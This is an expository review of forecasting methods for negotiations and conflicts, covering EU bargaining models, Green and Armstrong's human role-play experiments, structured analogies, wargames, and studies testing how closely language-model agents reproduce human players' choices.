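His method calibrates the scores to the 162 outcomes, and with 17 actors it has many numbers to adjust, so the better fit is no evidence that the new scores are right. Researchers have since extended the dataset to 125 proposals, about half of them from after 2004. They could test scores fitted to the older decisions on the newer ones, at least for governments that were already members.

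### Predicting that nothing will change

Averages are a natural baseline for a single negotiation, but for slow developments, predicting no change is a better one. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita gave his new model data from 1980 on about 100 countries and had it predict how democratic each would be in every year up to 2008. As a baseline, he kept each country at its 1980 score.

The baseline had the smaller average error up to 1990, and the model did better afterwards. Bueno de Mesquita interprets the early misses as the model predicting changes too early. But a forecast that comes true ten years late is wrong until then, and anyone acting on it in 1985 would have done better to expect no change.

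The later success is also weaker evidence than a forecast made in 1980 would be. The data ended in 1980, but the rule for estimating flexibility came from a theory published in 2009, after the Cold War had ended and many countries had become more democratic. A modeler who knows about these changes can unintentionally choose rules that favor change. Much of the change also happened in many countries at once, so 100 countries provide far fewer than 100 independent tests.

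### Errors in the data can favor the wrong model

The experts' estimates of positions contain mistakes, which hurt some models more than others. Slapin demonstrates this in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* by simulating a negotiation between two actors on 150 issues.

He generated the outcomes with a procedural model in which one actor makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Suppose current policy is at 0, the Council wants 30 and the Parliament, which makes the proposal, wants 80. The Parliament proposes 60, because the Council finds 60 as acceptable as 0. If a researcher mistakenly records the Council's position as 38, the model predicts 76, so an 8-point error in the input becomes a 16-point error in the prediction. If the prediction were instead the average of the two positions, the same mistake would change it by only 4 points.

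Slapin generated every outcome with the procedural model, added random errors to the positions and outcomes, then used a regression to test whether that model or the Nash bargaining solution explained the outcomes better. With a typical error of 4 points, the procedural model explained them better in 77% of simulations. With a typical error of 8 points, it did so in fewer than 2%.

*Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* (2013) defends the earlier results. It simulates positions closer to those researchers have found, and a true procedural model then predicts most accurately even when the data contain large errors. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether Slapin's two actors, with positions drawn at random, resemble the EU. It may also depend on how researchers compare the models, since Slapin entered both predictions into one regression, while the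 book's contest measured how far each forecast was from the outcome.

### Economic reforms after 1997

In a later test, *Compromises, Procedures, and the Costs of Failure*, Franchino and Mariotto (2025) examined 35 disputed issues from the EU's reforms of its budget and debt rules between 1997 and 2013. Failure to agree in these talks could have been very costly, especially during the debt crisis.

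| Method | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Compromise model | 18.5 |
| Procedural model, ignoring the fallback policy | 20.0 |
| Plain mean | 20.3 |
| Procedural model, including the fallback policy | 31.4 |
| Nash bargaining solution, including the fallback policy | 47.9 |

The compromise model won again, but it beat the plain mean by less than two points. It was closer to the outcome on 16 issues, the mean was closer on 15, and they tied on four.

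The procedural model usually assumes that a government accepts only proposals it prefers to existing policy. During a debt crisis, a government may accept much worse terms, because the alternative could be the breakup of the eurozone. Removing this assumption reduced the average error by 11 points. The same assumption could explain part of the poor results in 2006, although the stakes are rarely as high for everyday laws, such as those on tobacco labels.

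The reduced procedural model was closer to the outcome than the compromise model on 18 issues and further away on 11, with six ties. Its average error was still larger because it missed by more when it was wrong. A mediator who needs the exact terms might prefer the procedural model, while someone who mainly wants to avoid large errors would choose the compromise model.

Franchino and Mariotto also tested how errors in recorded positions affect the models. When they treated each model in turn as the true one and misplaced some positions, the compromise model missed by 3.3 points and the procedural model by 10.3, which supports Slapin's concern. This 7-point difference could not account for the whole 13-point gap between the compromise model and the usual procedural model, but it could easily hide a small advantage for the reduced version.

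### How many decisions a test needs

The number of cases limits how small a difference between models a test can reliably detect. Suppose the gap between two models' errors varies from issue to issue with a standard deviation of 20 points. An 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 8 points then requires about 50 issues. A difference of 5 points requires about 125, and one of 2 points nearly 800. Nine issues would give that chance only for differences of about 19 points or more.

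By this measure, 162 issues are enough to establish that the expected utility model did worse than the weighted mean in the EU, where the gap was almost 8 points, but too few to rank the best models. The number needed is probably higher, because the 162 issues come from only 66 proposals and issues within the same proposal are related.

Rival models should also be tested on the same cases, because a 20-point error on one set of issues may be harder to achieve than a 10-point error on another. Errors in the data still affect the results, but they are the same errors for every model.

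The baseline should use the same information as the model. For a simulation of the Belgian talks, a researcher could give the AI agents each party's position, seats and priorities, then put the same numbers into the compromise formula. If the agents and the formula were equally accurate, the simulated bargaining would have added nothing to the accuracy of the forecast. The formula takes seconds to calculate, so there is little reason to omit this comparison. A simulation could still be useful if it predicted something the formula cannot, such as a party walking out, but testing this would require talks that failed as well as talks that succeeded.

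## Human role-play tested on real conflicts

The compromise formula always predicts a deal, but people playing the parties can fail to reach one. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and a fellow editor negotiated royalties with the publisher of their journal. Armstrong was confident of an agreement, but the talks broke down, leaving both sides worse off. He later had other people read about the dispute or act it out. Armstrong (2001) reports in *Role Playing* that 12% of those who only read about it predicted a breakdown, compared with 42% of the role-play forecasts.

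Kesten Green, who questioned the CIA's figures for the expected utility model, reused several of Armstrong's cases and added new ones to test simulated interaction, a method that uses the players' decision as the forecast.

### From a real conflict to a role-play

One of Green's cases is a dispute over the Euphrates in 1975. Syria had built a dam and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow to Iraq. Both countries moved troops to the border, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and Saudi Arabia called the two sides to a meeting.

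*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) includes the briefing. It renamed Syria as Midistan, Iraq as Deltaland, Saudi Arabia as Concordia and the Euphrates as the Fluvium, but kept the real date and course of events. Five students played the foreign ministers and military advisers of Midistan and Deltaland and a minister from Concordia who mediated. Each role description was a paragraph or two long. Midistan's foreign minister read that his government had acted responsibly in a situation it had not caused, and Deltaland's read that his country depended on the river for farming and drinking water.

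In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) describes how he ran such sessions. The students read their roles before the description of the conflict, because people interpret the same facts differently once they have taken a side. They put on name badges, met in character and could improvise as long as they stayed true to the briefing. Most sessions lasted between half an hour and an hour. At the end, the players matched their group's decision to one on a fixed list. If they ran out of time, they chose the decision they thought the group would have reached.

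The water dispute had three options: Midistan releases more water, Deltaland bombs the dam, or Deltaland declares war. In the real dispute, Syria, which Midistan represented, released more water, and nine of the ten groups chose that option.

### Results for eight conflicts

Green compared the role-plays with two other methods. Students read about a conflict and picked the most likely decision from the same list, and so did game theorists he recruited by email. He also asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what to expect. Their median guess was that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and role-playing students 40%.

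*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) gives the combined results. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts and the chance of picking the right option at random.

| Conflict | Who took part | Players per group | Chance | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | Artists' union, Dutch government | 4 | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
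| 55% Pay Plan | American football players, team owners | 4 | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel | Appliance maker, supermarket chain | 4 | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telco Takeover | Two telephone companies | 4 | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Zenith Investment | One steelmaker's policy committee | 10 | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Personal Grievance | Employee, employer, mediator | 5 | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute | Syria, Iraq, mediator | 5 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
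| Nurses Dispute | Nurses' union, hospital, mediator | 5 | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | | | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages cover 354 forecasts by students, 101 by 23 game theorists and 105 from role-plays. The most common role-play answer was right in seven of the eight conflicts, all except Artists Protest, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three.

The game theorists' forecasts were opinions, not the output of formal models. They reported spending about 40 minutes on each conflict, and Green found no sign that they had built a model. Five economics students rated how far the game theorists' explanations applied game theory, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. The game theorists' 31% accuracy therefore can't be compared with that of a program like Bueno de Mesquita's.

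None of the conflicts had three sides with separate demands. Four had two sides, three had two sides and a mediator, and the steelmaker's committee belonged to a single firm. Armstrong expects role-play to work best with two parties because a situation with many viewpoints is harder to reproduce. Green's tests did not cover talks like those among five Belgian parties, each able to walk out.

### How much eight conflicts can prove

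The 105 role-play forecasts are not independent, because all the groups that played the water dispute read the same briefing, chose from the same three options and were compared with the same real outcome. Ignoring this, the 95% interval around 62% would run from about 53% to 71%. Having more groups play the water dispute would show more precisely what students do with that briefing, but not how often role-play is right in other conflicts.

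There were also fewer than 105 sessions. Armstrong counted two forecasts from each two-party session, one per side, and notes that the two would be highly correlated. The participant numbers show that the 36 role-play forecasts for the three conflicts he supplied came from 18 sessions.

The eight conflicts are the independent units. An accuracy of 62% corresponds to five right out of eight, which has a 95% interval of 31% to 86%. The lower end is no better than the accuracy of the students and game theorists. This calculation is somewhat harsh because it reduces each conflict to a single yes or no. Using the eight percentages in the table instead gives an interval of 45% to 79%.

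There is good evidence that role-play beat these game theorists on conflicts like these, and much weaker evidence that it is right 62% of the time. The comparison is more reliable because every method was tested on the same conflicts. Role-play was ahead of the game theorists in all eight, by 15 to 52 points. If the two methods were equally good, role-play would lead in all eight by chance about once in 256 times. Its average lead is 31 points, with an interval of roughly 21 to 41.

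Measuring the accuracy to within ten percentage points either way would take about 90 conflicts. With ten groups of five players per conflict, that means 4,500 people.

### The choice of conflicts

A different set of eight conflicts might have given a different result. According to Green, two commentaries on his 2002 paper, one by Paul Goodwin and one by Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and colleagues, suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. Green therefore looked at which conflicts game theorists had tried to predict and added three similar ones. One was the water dispute, since sharing a common resource is a standard problem in game theory.

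The game theorists were right 39% of the time on the new conflicts, compared with 26% on the five older ones. Most of the improvement came from the water dispute, and none of their seven forecasts for the telephone takeover was right. Role-play scored 63% on the new conflicts and 61% on the old ones. These results only partly answer the objection, because three conflicts can't represent every type that might suit game theory.

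In a favorable commentary, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) tested whether Green had picked conflicts that were unusually hard to judge. Role-play reduced the error by 48% in the three conflicts that unaided judges found easiest and by 50% in the three they found hardest, so he saw no sign of bias. But even the easy group included a conflict that judges got right only 29% of the time, so the test can't show whether role-play would help with conflicts whose outcome most people foresee.

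Armstrong also removed a sixth conflict, in which the board of a drug company had to decide whether to withdraw a dangerous product, Panalba. Game theorists had predicted the board's decision 84% of the time, and role-players 76%. He said he removed it because the regulators were absent, so the opposing sides did not interact. This is sensible, but he gave the reason after seeing the results, and a year earlier he had included the same case in his average for role-play. Including it would make the overall figures 63% for role-play and 37% for game theorists, still a large gap.

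He was not a neutral judge, because he had run the earlier experiments and supplied four of the original six conflicts. With the editor's permission, he had also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers.

Both men asked game theorists to repeat the work, Green in his reply to the commentators. Three years later, he could find no research comparing the accuracy of reasonable alternative methods except his own and Armstrong's. The main evidence for simulated interaction thus comes from a small circle of researchers who favored the method.

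### Disguise and answer lists

The disguises seem to have worked, since nobody reported recognizing any of the three new conflicts. In the 2002 experiments, one game theorist recognized the artists' protest, and Green discarded the answer. One student recognized the steelmaker but did not remember its decision or tell her group. Because participants reported this themselves, anyone with only a vague memory of a case would not be counted.

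The pay dispute is an exception because the printed briefing names the National Football League and the year, 1982. The role-play sessions took place before the players' strike, but the game theorists answered long after it, so any memory of it would have favored the game theorists. Of their forecasts, 88% predicted a strike, but these were split evenly between a short, a medium and a long one, and only the long one was correct.

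This was also the only case that Armstrong described as a forecast made before the outcome was known. He published his prediction of a strike in a newspaper on 8 July 1982. Six of the ten role-play forecasts predicted a strike, compared with 27% of the forecasts by people who only read about the dispute. The ten forecasts came from five sessions, so this test is small.

The answer lists are a bigger problem. Chance accuracy is 17% with six options and 33% with three, but it is a fair baseline only if all the options are plausible. In the water dispute, two of the three options were acts of war, and there was no option for a meeting that ended without a result. Anyone who expected the ministers to avoid war had only one answer left. Of the students who only read the briefing, 51% chose it, which is a more realistic baseline for that conflict than 33%.

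Six of the eight lists were written after the conflicts had ended. Someone who knows the outcome will include it in the list, whereas a forecaster working beforehand might leave it out. Knowing the outcome can also influence which facts go into the briefing.

The accuracy score also depends on how finely the list divides the possible outcomes. In the artists' protest, the government gave in completely, which only 29% of the role-play forecasts predicted. But 13 of the 14 forecasts predicted that the artists would win at least some concessions, so role-play would have scored 93% if the only options had been "concessions" and "no concessions".

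Green checked this by asking five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. In three conflicts, including the water dispute, most raters thought no option fully matched what had happened. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and random picks 4.1. The raters agreed with each other only modestly, but role-play still scored highest in every conflict.

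### Imagining the other side without meeting it

To test whether role-players do better simply because they know more about the parties, Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for two of the conflicts. The pairs discussed the conflict from the parties' points of view and then predicted the decision. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the roles.

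In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) repeated the idea on a larger scale. They asked participants to consider nine conflicts from the other side's point of view, as advisers often tell negotiators to do.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | – | 28% |
| Role thinking by 27 naval postgraduate students, treated as experts | 101 | 31% |
| Role thinking by 103 second-year students | 107 | 33% |
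| Novices playing the roles and interacting | not given | 60% |

Thinking hard about the other side was barely more accurate than guessing. This supports the explanation that role-play is accurate because of the interaction, in which each party reacts to offers and refusals that nobody could predict.

However, the experiments don't fully isolate the effect of interaction. Role thinkers try to understand every party and then predict an outcome, while role-players take one side and make a decision for it, so their tasks would differ even without interaction. To separate the effects of interaction and role-taking, a researcher would need a third group whose members each play one role but decide alone.

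The drug company case comes closest to this. Armstrong describes a study by Brief and colleagues in which 44 people each voted as a board member who could not attend the meeting, and 39% voted to withdraw the drug. When people played the board together, no board withdrew it. The discussion evidently moved the decision toward what the real company did, but this is a single case.

Role-play also uses more people. Green's 105 forecasts required 492 participants, almost five per forecast. Pooling the forecasts of five role thinkers would probably not match role-play's accuracy, since pooling helps little when the individual forecasts are barely better than chance.

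### Structured analogies

A cheaper method is to ask experts about similar conflicts in the past. On their own, people tend to stop at the first comparison that supports what they already believe, so Green and Armstrong asked experts to list as many similar cases as they could and rate the similarity of each from 0 to 10. The experts then matched each case's outcome to one of the listed options for the current conflict. The forecast is the option matched to the most similar case, even if the expert expects a different outcome.

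For the telephone takeover, one expert listed three similar cases: a bank takeover (similarity 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank case suggested a sale at about the price offered, but the bidder bought only the target's mobile business. Only 8% of the structured forecasts for this conflict were right.

Across all eight conflicts, 46% of 97 forecasts from structured analogies were correct, compared with 32% of 106 forecasts by experts using unaided judgment. Green's (2003) doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, gives 45% for 60 forecasts by experts working alone. Role-play was more accurate in seven of the eight conflicts, but by three percentage points or less in two of them.

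Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and knew the closest one from direct experience. That figure rests on only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict, and the researchers found this subgroup by comparing several. Long experience in conflict management did not improve accuracy. In the 22 cases where experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies, they were right 25% of the time, while the rule of forecasting from the analogies would have been right 45% of the time.

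Structured analogies are a practical baseline for any simulation because an expert working alone typically needed 30 minutes to use the method. For the Belgian talks, a researcher could ask several specialists to list and rate earlier government formations before running any role-play.

### Wargames and tabletop exercises

Green's results are hard to transfer to wargames and tabletop exercises, which are role-plays where officers or officials act out a crisis. Unlike his sessions, these exercises often have many actors and a long chain of decisions, and organizers may run them only once. The crisis may also never happen, which leaves no outcome to compare with the game.

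Some accounts do compare a game with later events. Armstrong cites David Halberstam's history of a role-play in which American officers tested the bombing of North Vietnam. The game suggested that limited bombing would fail and that any bombing would be worse than none. The president chose limited bombing, and it failed. Green describes a similar case at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose executives acted out a new wholesale market in 1999. They ignored the result because the behavior seemed so unlike what they expected, but a manager later said the exercise had predicted the future.

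Both stories are weak evidence. People retell the games that came true, but calculating a hit rate would also require counting the ones that did not, and nobody did that.

Since 1908, students at Washington and Lee University in the United States have held mock political conventions for the party out of power, usually two or three months before the real convention. Players represent states, interest groups and politicians, so the role-play has far more actors than any of Green's. Through 1984, the students picked the real nominee 13 times out of 18.

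That is 72%, higher than Green's average, and the students made every forecast before the event. But over the 12 conventions after opinion polls began in 1936, the poll leader won the nomination eight times, and the students were also right eight times. They could presumably read the polls, so the role-play may have added nothing to what the polls showed.

Organizers of wargames could build a similar record. Before the game, they would write down smaller decisions that might come up in reality within a year or two even if the main crisis does not, such as whether a government will join a sanctions regime, and list the possible answers. Several separate groups would then play the same scenario, and the organizers would also collect forecasts from people who had only read the briefing.

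Several cheap games would be more informative than a single elaborate game. Armstrong found little evidence that expensive realism or expert players improve accuracy, and he recommends about ten sessions, half using one description of the situation and half using another. In Green's experiments, a single role-play forecast was wrong 38% of the time on average, while the most common answer across all the groups was wrong in one conflict out of eight.

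## AI agents compared with human players

AI agents could act out conflicts like Green's far more cheaply than human role-players, if they behaved enough like the people they replace. Researchers test this at two levels, and agents can pass at one level but fail at the other. In individual tests, researchers give an agent information about one person and check whether it makes the same choices as that person. In group tests, they have several agents decide something together and check whether the results resemble those of human groups.

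### One agent for one person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI voice program to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered survey questions, played economic games and took part in five experiments. A language model then read each person's interview and predicted that person's answers. Participants repeated the tasks two weeks later. Because people are inconsistent, their agreement with their own earlier answers serves as a practical ceiling on the model's accuracy.

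The original agents matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*. In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and varied the information it was given about each person. Errors in the games are measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

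| Information about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in economic games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Dividing by the ceiling makes these results look better than they are. The best agents reached 92% of the ceiling (72.8/79.5), but agents given only demographic details reached 76%.

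More information did not make the agents more accurate in the games, which included the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, about the same as every agent's. The agents also stayed closer than people did to the choices that earn the most money. The interviews improved only the prediction of attitudes and personality. The game results are more relevant to simulated negotiations, because bargaining consists of strategic choices.

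The agents were also too similar to one another. Their survey answers varied 70% as much as people's when the agents had only demographic details, and 87% as much when they had the interviews and surveys. In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), Xie, Liang and colleagues compared data from 15 models with seven social surveys, looking at patterns such as how people's characteristics go together and the order of events in their lives. When the models had little information about each simulated person, they tended to reduce real variety to a few simplified types. Training on data from the field seemed to help, but those results are preliminary.

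Agents can be accurate but vary too little, because the most typical answer is the safest guess. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes "digital twins" of survey participants whose accuracy reached 87.7% of the human ceiling, but whose answers varied markedly less than the participants' did. Suppose 70% of people would accept a certain offer. An agent that always accepts is right 70% of the time, but a simulation built from such agents contains no refusals. If one refusal is enough to end the talks, the simulation omits the responses that matter most.

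### Groups in laboratory games

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) first had GPT-4o agents reproduce two published experiments and then used the agents to predict the results of new ones.

In the first experiment, a bystander sees one player refuse to share money with another and can pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. Someone else then decides how much money to entrust to the bystander. The experimenter triples this amount, and the bystander decides how much to return. People entrusted more to bystanders who had punished, and those bystanders did return more.

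The simplest agents punished every time. Cross and colleagues gave each agent a background and personality and added a step in which it considered what kind of person its partner was. These agents reproduced both findings. They entrusted punishers with 9 percentage points more of their money than non-punishers, while people entrusted them with 16 points more.

The effect looks smaller among agents than among people, but the agents' choices also varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 14 points compared with 38 for people. Relative to that spread, the effect was larger among agents (0.63 standard deviations) than among people (0.44). Someone who used the agents to plan a human experiment would recruit about 40 people per group but would need about 80. Park and colleagues found the same problem in their five experiments, where even the best-informed agents typically overstated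 effects by a factor of 4.9.

The second experiment used groups of four. Each player had 10 points and chose how many to put into a pot, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally. In some games, players could send gossip to a person's future partners, and in others they could also vote to exclude someone from a round. The agents reproduced three of the six human findings. When Cross and colleagues added a step in which agents considered their long-term earnings, they reproduced five, missing only the slow decline in people's contributions when gossip was the only sanction. When the added step was about emotions instead, agents contributed more with gossip alone than with gossip and exclusion, the opposite of what people did.

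Adding steps until the agents match the human results is calibration, so the two extra findings are weak evidence. The revised agents still reproduced the first experiment, which is a small independent check, although GPT-4o may have read about both studies in training. Checking the new predictions on people would be a better test, but Cross and colleagues had not yet done this for either one. In the simulation, agents punished 65% of the time when others would learn of it and 49% when they would not. Open discussion before each round raised the agents' contributions from 35.8 to 38.2 points per group, out of a possible 40.

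Simulated agents can also match a human group's overall behavior without acting like the individuals in it. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents running on a Llama 4 model reproduced how much people cooperated overall in a social dilemma played on a network, but not the differences between people or the way people adjusted to their neighbors' choices. Such a simulation might predict overall cooperation under similar conditions, but there is little reason to trust it when conditions change.

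How closely agents match people can also depend on the players' worldviews. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) used Port of Mars, a game in which players balance their own points against the upkeep of a shared settlement. Agents with individualist worldviews scored much like the corresponding people, while agents with communitarian worldviews scored far worse.

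### How small errors grow when agents interact

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* describes two ways errors by individual agents can affect a whole simulation. These errors can spread and grow as agents react to one another, or the agents can all drift toward the answer the model tends to give.

A rule that requires everyone's consent magnifies small errors, even when the agents don't influence each other. Suppose each of five party leaders would accept a draft 70% of the time, and the agents playing them accept 80% of the time. All five leaders would accept a given draft 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but all five agents would accept it 33% of the time (0.8⁵). After four drafts, the chance of a deal is 52% for the leaders and 80% for the agents, so a ten-point error in each agent leads to a 28-point error in the outcome.

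The error can grow when agents hear one another. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 discussions in which people tried to solve a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Each agent ran on a DeepSeek model and started with the answer one real participant had given before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every participant spoke, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

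Shao then hid the other agents' messages. In chat mode, 31% of groups reached full agreement without the messages and 87% with them, so interaction caused most of the agreement. The messages also raised the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer from 5% to 32%. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed even without messages, probably because the agents ignored their assigned answers and solved the puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words, the reasoning agents still nearly always agreed, but 74% of groups agreed on a wrong answer.

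Subtracting a fixed amount from the agreement rate can't correct this error, because its direction seems to depend on the task. In a classroom discussion of the ethics of hiring with AI, which has no correct answer, the agents held on to their opinions more firmly than the students did, though that comparison covers only five groups. Coalition talks also have no correct answer, but their participants have to reach a common result, as in the puzzle.

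An agent can also be a poor stand-in for a person because it is better at the task. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had 748 people discuss a survival exercise in groups of four and elect a leader. Agents matched to the participants then read the human discussion and voted. They did not hold their own discussions, because in early trials their conversations had gone in directions that the human ones never took. When the agents could see names and genders, those running on Gemini chose the same leader as the people in 46% of groups, compared with 25% expected by chance. Agents running on Claude matched people less often but chose better leaders, who scored 2% below the best member of the group, while the leaders people chose scored 14.5% below.

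### A wargame with national security experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared AI models with 214 people from the military, government, intelligence and universities, who played in 48 teams. In the scenario, small Chinese militia vessels confront an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. Each team advised the US president and chose from 21 possible actions over two moves. Between the moves, a new AI weapon misfired and killed or injured Chinese crew members, whatever the team had recommended.

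GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game 80 times each. In each game, a single model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary advisers and then chose their actions. The models' overall pattern of choices overlapped considerably with the experts'. Both the models and the experts responded to whether China wanted to escalate but not to the accuracy of the weapon. GPT-3.5 also responded to how well the crew was trained, which made no difference to the experts.

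Lamparth and colleagues compared how often language models and human experts chose each of 21 actions. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions. Finding no significant difference is a loose standard for a match, because with 48 human teams and 80 AI games, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points would not be significant for an action that half the teams choose.

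The models and the experts differed systematically on the remaining actions. All three models favored holding fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets. Of the human teams that chose restraint in the first move, 65% turned aggressive in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the actions they chose. These three models are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better. Researchers can still run this quick test before comparing agents with people. If a team of pacifists acts like a team of sociopaths, the roles have no effect,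 and the simulation can't show how different governments would behave.

### Four crisis exercises

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four training exercises that students at American universities had played. One dealt with the Middle East, one with the trade war and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan, one with the dispute over Greenland and the Arctic, and one with a wildfire in the United States. Each student team represented one actor, such as Qatar, Japan or the disaster agency FEMA. In each round, the team chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two.

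Six models received the same briefings and menus. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which a model chose exactly the same action as the students.

| Model | Round one (63 decisions) | Round two (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 26 |
| Mistral 3 | 48 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32 | 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 25 | 23 |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17 to 33% of the time. The best models were clearly above that range in round one, but none were in round two.

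Solopova and colleagues take the fall as a sign that models and people update their strategies differently, but part of it occurs because the wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, counts only in round one, where it adds 18 decisions. Gemini matched 34 of the 63 decisions in that round. If 13 of those matches came from the wildfire exercise, it matched 21 of the other 45, or 47%. Its fall to 33% would then be about a third smaller than in the table.

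The models also had less information than the students in round two. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. Each model, prompted to act as an experienced intelligence analyst, had to give every actor's decisions for both rounds in a single reply, so it chose its second-round actions without seeing what the students had done in the first. The study therefore measures how well a single analyst's plan matches the choices of several student teams, and separate AI governments never responded to one another. The Taiwan wargame also lacked separate AI agents responding to one another, because one model wrote every adviser's lines.

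Solopova and colleagues also measured how much the models agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Among the six models, alpha was 0.41, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two models picking at random would agree a quarter of the time, this corresponds to agreeing on about 56% of decisions.

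Alpha fell to 0.39 when the students' choices were included. The drop looks small because only 6 of the 21 possible pairs then involve the students, and the average for those six pairs must be about 0.34 to produce it. The models thus agreed with one another somewhat more than with the students. They also gave similar reasons for their choices, most often the need for stability and de-escalation, and seldom rivalry or power. A simulation in which one such model plays every government could make the governments too alike.

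The developers of at least five of the six models have since released newer ones, including GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Nobody appears to have repeated the exercises with the newer models, so the rankings cover models that researchers would no longer choose.

### How often two human teams would agree

A score of 54% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two student teams playing the same actor would choose the same action. If they would agree 55% of the time, Gemini was about as close to the students as another student team would have been, but if they would agree 90% of the time, it was far off. Solopova and colleagues report the choices of only one student team per actor, so their data can't provide this agreement rate.

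Green's role-plays suggest that the ceiling varies widely. In the water dispute, nine of ten groups chose the same option, so two groups picked at random would agree about 80% of the time. In the telephone takeover, 40% of forecasts chose the correct option out of four, so two forecasts picked at random would agree between 28% and 52% of the time, depending on how the rest were split among the other three options.

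A model can agree with human teams more often than they agree with each other. If 60% of student teams would choose sanctions, 25% a summit and 15% a military exercise, two random teams would agree 44.5% of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²). A model that always chose sanctions would agree with a random team 60% of the time. Researchers should therefore also compare the distribution of choices, which would show that the model never chooses the other two options.

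The ceiling probably also drops from one round to the next, because student teams in two separate sessions would make different choices in round one and so face different situations in round two. The teams might diverge as much as the models did.

None of these studies reports how often two human groups in the same role make the same choice. The Taiwan wargame comes closest, since all 48 teams played the same role. Lamparth and colleagues could randomly split the teams in half and count how many of the 21 actions the halves differ on. Without that number, it is unclear whether matching 16 actions is a good result.

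*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) calculates how closely a simulation can be shown to match the result of one human experiment. Groups of five people had to pool facts that only some members knew, and groups with an AI facilitator brought out an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without one. With 70 groups in each condition, the standard error of this difference was 0.81 facts. Even an unlimited number of simulated groups could not show that a simulation is accurate to within less than 1.33 facts (1.645 × 0.81), almost half the effect. Halving that margin would take about 280 human groups per condition.

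In the same study, simulated groups running on Claude Sonnet gained only 1.0 fact from the facilitator. They already brought out 27.2 of the 30 facts without help, so their gain could not have been as large as the human groups'.

For exercises like those of Solopova and colleagues, the simplest solution is to have at least two student teams play each actor in separate sessions. Estimating the ceiling to within five percentage points would take nearly 400 pairs of decisions per round, or more if decisions within an exercise are related. With 63 pairs, the margin of error is about twelve points.

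### Players and governments

An AI agent that matched human players perfectly would also make their mistakes. In Green's eight conflicts, role-play was right 62% of the time on average, so a perfect copy of those players would be too. An imperfect copy would probably do worse. For example, if an agent agreed with the players on 54% of three-option decisions, and was equally likely to agree whether they were right or wrong, it would be right about 42% of the time.

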